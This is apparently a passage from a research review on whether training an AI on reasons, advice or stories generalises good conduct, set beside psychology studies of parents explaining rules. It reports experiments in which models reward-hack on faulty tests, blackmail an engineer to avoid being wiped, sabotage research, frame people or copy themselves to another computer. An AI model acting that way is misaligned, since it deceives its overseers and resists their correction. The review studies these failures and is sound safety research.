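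The model was then trained on programming problems with faulty tests, so that hacking earned the reward. The misconduct spread more than in models that had never seen the documents. Overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. Putting a similar message in the prompt during training did prevent the spread.

Jose and Stastny think that training on documents can teach a model a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. When they used documents to link hacking with particular ethical views that the model had not previously connected with it, models that learned to hack took on those views. The main experiment can't show whether good conduct persists when bad conduct is rewarded, because the documents expressed approval of the hacking.

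*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested that more directly, with models that had already been through several stages of training meant to give them a good character. When the researchers rewarded hacking on programming tasks, the character training did not stop the models from hacking. The result doesn't show whether good conduct learned from accounts of others would be lost sooner than good conduct learned from a model's own replies.

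In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues found that accounts of bad conduct had a lasting effect on some models. They started with models trained on accounts of a Claude that hacks and models that were not, and trained them all to be helpful. Afterwards, hardly any of the models reasoned about how to get a higher reward. The researchers then trained them with a grader that accepted hacks as well as honest solutions. All of them hacked more, but those trained on the accounts of hacking were much more likely to reason about the reward while doing so.

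## Showing the behaviour or giving the reasons for it

A boy can watch his mother wipe the table, and she can also tell him that crumbs bring ants and that his sister has to eat there next. Psychologists have long suspected that a child who hears the reason is more likely to make the rule his own, and Anthropic has come to a similar view about its models. The documents that Tice and colleagues used can't show whether the reasons make a difference, because each one gave both the AI's choice and its reasons.

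### Declining to blackmail

In one of Anthropic's fictional dilemmas, an AI reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to wipe the AI and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests like this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average.

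The researchers had Claude write many similar dilemmas, then trained the model on about 10,000 replies in which the AI declined to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new replies using extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave important decisions to people, and deleted the instructions before training. These replies discussed the ethics of the situation more, and training on them worked much better.

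In another set of examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. One user, a security architect for a power grid, asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be able to affect without a person's approval. The AI declines to name a figure, explains why the people who run the grid should decide, and suggests ways to make approval faster.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct afterwards |
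|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas in which the AI declines | about 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas in which it declines and reasons more about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with the same kind of reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice therefore matched the best result from training on dilemmas with a small fraction of the text, although the advice never showed an AI under threat. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit that looks for a wider range of misconduct. Anthropic had trained one of its products, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemma examples. That model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such examples. The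 two products differ in other ways, so the audit is better evidence that training on advice carries over to new settings.

### What the reasons contribute

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But the advice also covered a wider range of situations than the dilemmas did, and the replies with more reasoning may simply have been better.

Wider coverage can't explain the fall from 15% to 3%, because both sets of replies came from the same kind of dilemma, but it may explain part of the advantage of advice. In a different experiment, the researchers rewarded a model during training for handling harmful requests well. They added tool descriptions to some tasks and made the background instructions more varied, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were no use for the tasks, yet the model improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas. These changes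 included no reasons for the behaviour, so variety helps by itself.

The quality of the replies also matters. To make the advice, Claude drafted a reply, compared it with part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and rewrote it to fit better. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19% instead of 1%, hardly better than with no extra training. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised misconduct only to 2%. The drafts were already meant to follow the constitution, so just asking for principled advice was not enough. But these results don't show whether the rewriting improved the reasons, the advice itself or both.

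The comparison between the two sets of dilemma replies has a similar weakness. Anthropic published an extract from each. In the extract from the set without extra instructions, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity. In the other extract, an AI refuses to falsify records, discusses its obligations at more length, and plans to tell people that they are judging it by a bad measure. So both AIs give reasons, and the second also does something the first doesn't. To isolate the effect of reasons, an experimenter would have to keep the AI's conduct the same and change only the explanation.

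de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came closer to this with a small model and everyday questions about food, pests and pets. One version of the training replies gave weight to the suffering of animals. Another kept the same practical recommendations but replaced that rationale with ordinary practical reasons. Models trained on the first version showed more concern for animals in new conversations. However, another language model scored them on how much concern they expressed, and a model trained on text about animal suffering will naturally mention it more. The scores don't show whether it would recommend anything different when the humane option costs more.

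The same researchers tried to teach a model to put a box round every final answer. They trained it on mathematics problems and tested it on other subjects, such as advice about gifts.

| What came with the boxed answers in training | Boxed answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| A sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| A sentence saying that the question came from a larger set of problems | 62.5% |

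The last sentence has nothing to do with boxes, yet it produced about 60% of the improvement, which De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain. Other irrelevant sentences helped less, but all of them helped. Any experiment that adds explanations to training examples therefore needs a comparison with equally long text that explains nothing, and Kutasov and colleagues don't report one.

The helpful sentence in this experiment is also a rule rather than a reason, since it doesn't explain what the boxes are for. It seems to work because the model writes the rule and then follows it. The model boxed its answers just as reliably when it was trained on everything in the reply except the boxed answer.

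Something like this may happen in the blackmail test. In a published example, a model trained on advice lists five things it could do about the engineer, including passing the gossip to his superiors. It rejects blackmail as manipulative and concludes that the company has the right to replace it. If the model behaves well because it writes this reasoning out, it might behave less well when it decides without writing anything. Nobody has tested that here, and the training examples contained only explanations addressed to the user, with no private reasoning.

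Good conduct can also generalise when a model has no written reasons to copy. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data for an OpenAI model with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model trained only on the usual data, it did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. In another run the added conversations were all about health, and the model still cheated less on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. Because the model learned from its own attempts, these results make it harder to believe that a model has to study someone else's reasons before its conduct will generalise. They don't refute Kutasov and colleagues, though,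 because some of the rewarded traits, such as being open about uncertainty, involve explaining oneself.

### Documents and stories about good AIs

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents before teaching them to converse. Claude wrote the documents, which included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Many discussed the constitution, and some criticised it. Others were stories about AIs that act as the constitution recommends, and these narrated the character's thoughts and feelings as well as its decision. Most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

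A large set of documents with an emphasis on stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the mixture. These figures can't be compared directly with the 1% for advice, because the models and tests were different. The researchers are unsure what made the stories work. They wrote many of them to show an AI with good mental health, one that sets boundaries and handles criticism calmly, but any stories about kind AIs might have worked equally well.

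Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. This is only mild reassurance that models don't learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The models that did well on both measures had generally trained on more documents, and the documents could have improved memory and conduct separately.

Next, the researchers took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the documents, and gave them all reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth and continued to improve. But the rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents, so the result doesn't show whether that conduct would survive rewards for acting differently. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

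The results were less encouraging when the later rewards were neutral, as in OpenAI's experiment with good and bad accounts of AIs. The accounts included reasons but mostly had little lasting effect. The copy trained on good accounts did behave better in a blackmail scenario, which resembles Anthropic's result. So either the reasons were the wrong kind, or reasons in documents need later training that supports them. The companies' results might differ because Anthropic's documents describe a whole character while OpenAI's accounts describe single decisions, but the two companies changed too many other things at once for anyone to tell.

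Jagadeesh and colleagues did train against the good conduct, by fine-tuning their model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Its behaviour elsewhere deteriorated less than the comparison model's. This is closer to a test of changed incentives than anything in *Teaching Claude Why*, though their model learned the good conduct from its own rewarded attempts and not from documents.

In a more recent assessment from Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude had been involved in real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems. This assessment is compatible with the May results, because advice can generalise better than examples of declining blackmail and still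 leave a model that misbehaves in situations nobody thought to include. Lindsey's assessment is the better guide to how a model will behave in real use, because the May results come mostly from a few invented dilemmas.

### Claude's beliefs and the model's own

Anthropic found that in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved quite often when the AI in the story was called Claude, and considerably more when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a drama and falls back on what it learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. If they are right, some of its good behaviour depended on its playing a character called Claude. Values the model had made its own should have survived a change of name, which is about the smallest change of setting an experimenter could make.

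The researchers also asked models trained on the documents what Claude thinks about various questions and, separately, what "you" think, and the answers differed. The gap remained after further training on replies that fitted the constitution, and it also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5. A model that can describe Claude's values may therefore know them without holding them, as the goalkeeper knows what the striker wants. But such answers are weak evidence about conduct, as Baines and colleagues found with models that endorsed a charter and broke it. Comparing what the model does under the two descriptions when the stakes are the same would be more informative.

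### Explanations before demonstrations

If reasons help, it may also matter when they appear in a model's training. Li and colleagues had trained a model on documents about a philosophy of impermanence, and then on replies by Claude that applied it. The philosophy was meant to make the model less inclined to protect itself at other people's expense. A second model was trained only on the replies. De la Fuente and Conmy trained both models further on ordinary questions, with answers written by the original model, and then tested both in scenarios where an AI could let someone die or copy itself to another computer.

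At its worst point, the model trained only on the replies had lost 88% of the improvement in its conduct, while the model trained on the documents first had lost 39%. Both declined even though nothing in the later training rewarded selfishness. The documents seem to have slowed the loss, but there was only one run of each, and the replies-only model also had less training on the philosophy overall. Nobody tried giving the documents after the replies, so the result can't show that the order mattered.

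Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a less persistent effect. They trained models to show compassion for animals, using either documents or questions and answers. Training on documents brought the score on their test to 77%, against 40% for questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples of ordinary conversation. The two scores are also hard to compare because the documents supplied about 27 times as many training tokens. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions have and that leads to more efficient and innovative work, but never argued that anyone ought to care about animals. If reasons contributed to the high score, they were reasons of self-interest.

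De la Fuente and Conmy found it most useful to mix ordinary examples into the training from the start. The examples had to be in the model's own words. When they added these examples only afterwards, the model recovered abilities it had lost, but its conduct got worse again.

### Parents who explain

The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways parents discipline children. They can use their power by commanding, threatening or punishing, they can withdraw affection, or they can explain how the child's act affects someone else, which Hoffman called induction. In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein reported a study of American children aged about 12. Among middle-class children, those whose mothers often used induction tended to feel more guilt about wrongdoing and to be rated more considerate by their classmates. Those whose mothers relied on power tended to score lower. Among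 working-class children, the study found few clear links.

Hoffman later proposed that memory helps turn a parent's reason into a child's own. The boy remembers that crumbs spoil his sister's breakfast, and feels bad about it, but forgets his mother telling him, so he no longer attributes the thought to her. A boy who says "Mum thinks tables should be clean" hasn't reached that point, and the model that gives one answer for Claude and another for itself resembles him in this respect, whatever the cause.

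In 1994 Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued that explaining is not always the better method. A child has to perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it, and he can perceive it without accepting it. A clear explanation helps him perceive it. Acceptance depends more on whether the demand seems fair, whether he wants to go along with the parent, and whether the value feels like his own idea. A child who has heard about the ants ten times may stop listening, while a sharp word from a mother who seldom raises her voice shows him that she means it. Their distinction is close to the one between inferring a goal and adopting it, and it gives a reason to doubt that better explanations alone would make a learner want what it already understands.

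Most of the evidence on parents is correlational, and children's behaviour may shape how their parents treat them. A calm child, for example, is easier to reason with. In 1986 Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney watched mothers with their own sons and with other people's. Boys with serious behaviour problems drew more commands and disapproval from all the mothers, including those whose own sons had no such problems. Parents and children also share genes, so a patient mother may have a considerate son for reasons unrelated to what she says. And mothers who explain why the table should be clean may also be the ones who wipe it, in which case their children also had more examples to watch.

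Experiments can avoid these problems, though they are somewhat less realistic. In 1969 Ross Parke had boys hear an unpleasant noise when they picked up certain attractive toys, and gave some of them a reason not to touch those toys. When left by themselves, the boys who had heard a reason touched the toys less, and the loudness and timing of the noise affected their behaviour less. So reasons can cause restraint when the adult is out of the room. But Parke tested the boys in the same session with the same toys, and a reason may have helped simply by making it clearer which toys the adult meant.

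Talking about values can also have no effect or backfire. The children in Rushton's study gave less two months later if the adult's generosity had come with a sermon. Trials of parenting courses assign families at random, but most courses change several habits at once, including praise, punishment and explanation. A fairer test would have all the parents enforce the same rule equally firmly, but only some of them give the reason for it. Weeks later, a stranger could offer the children something for breaking the rule.
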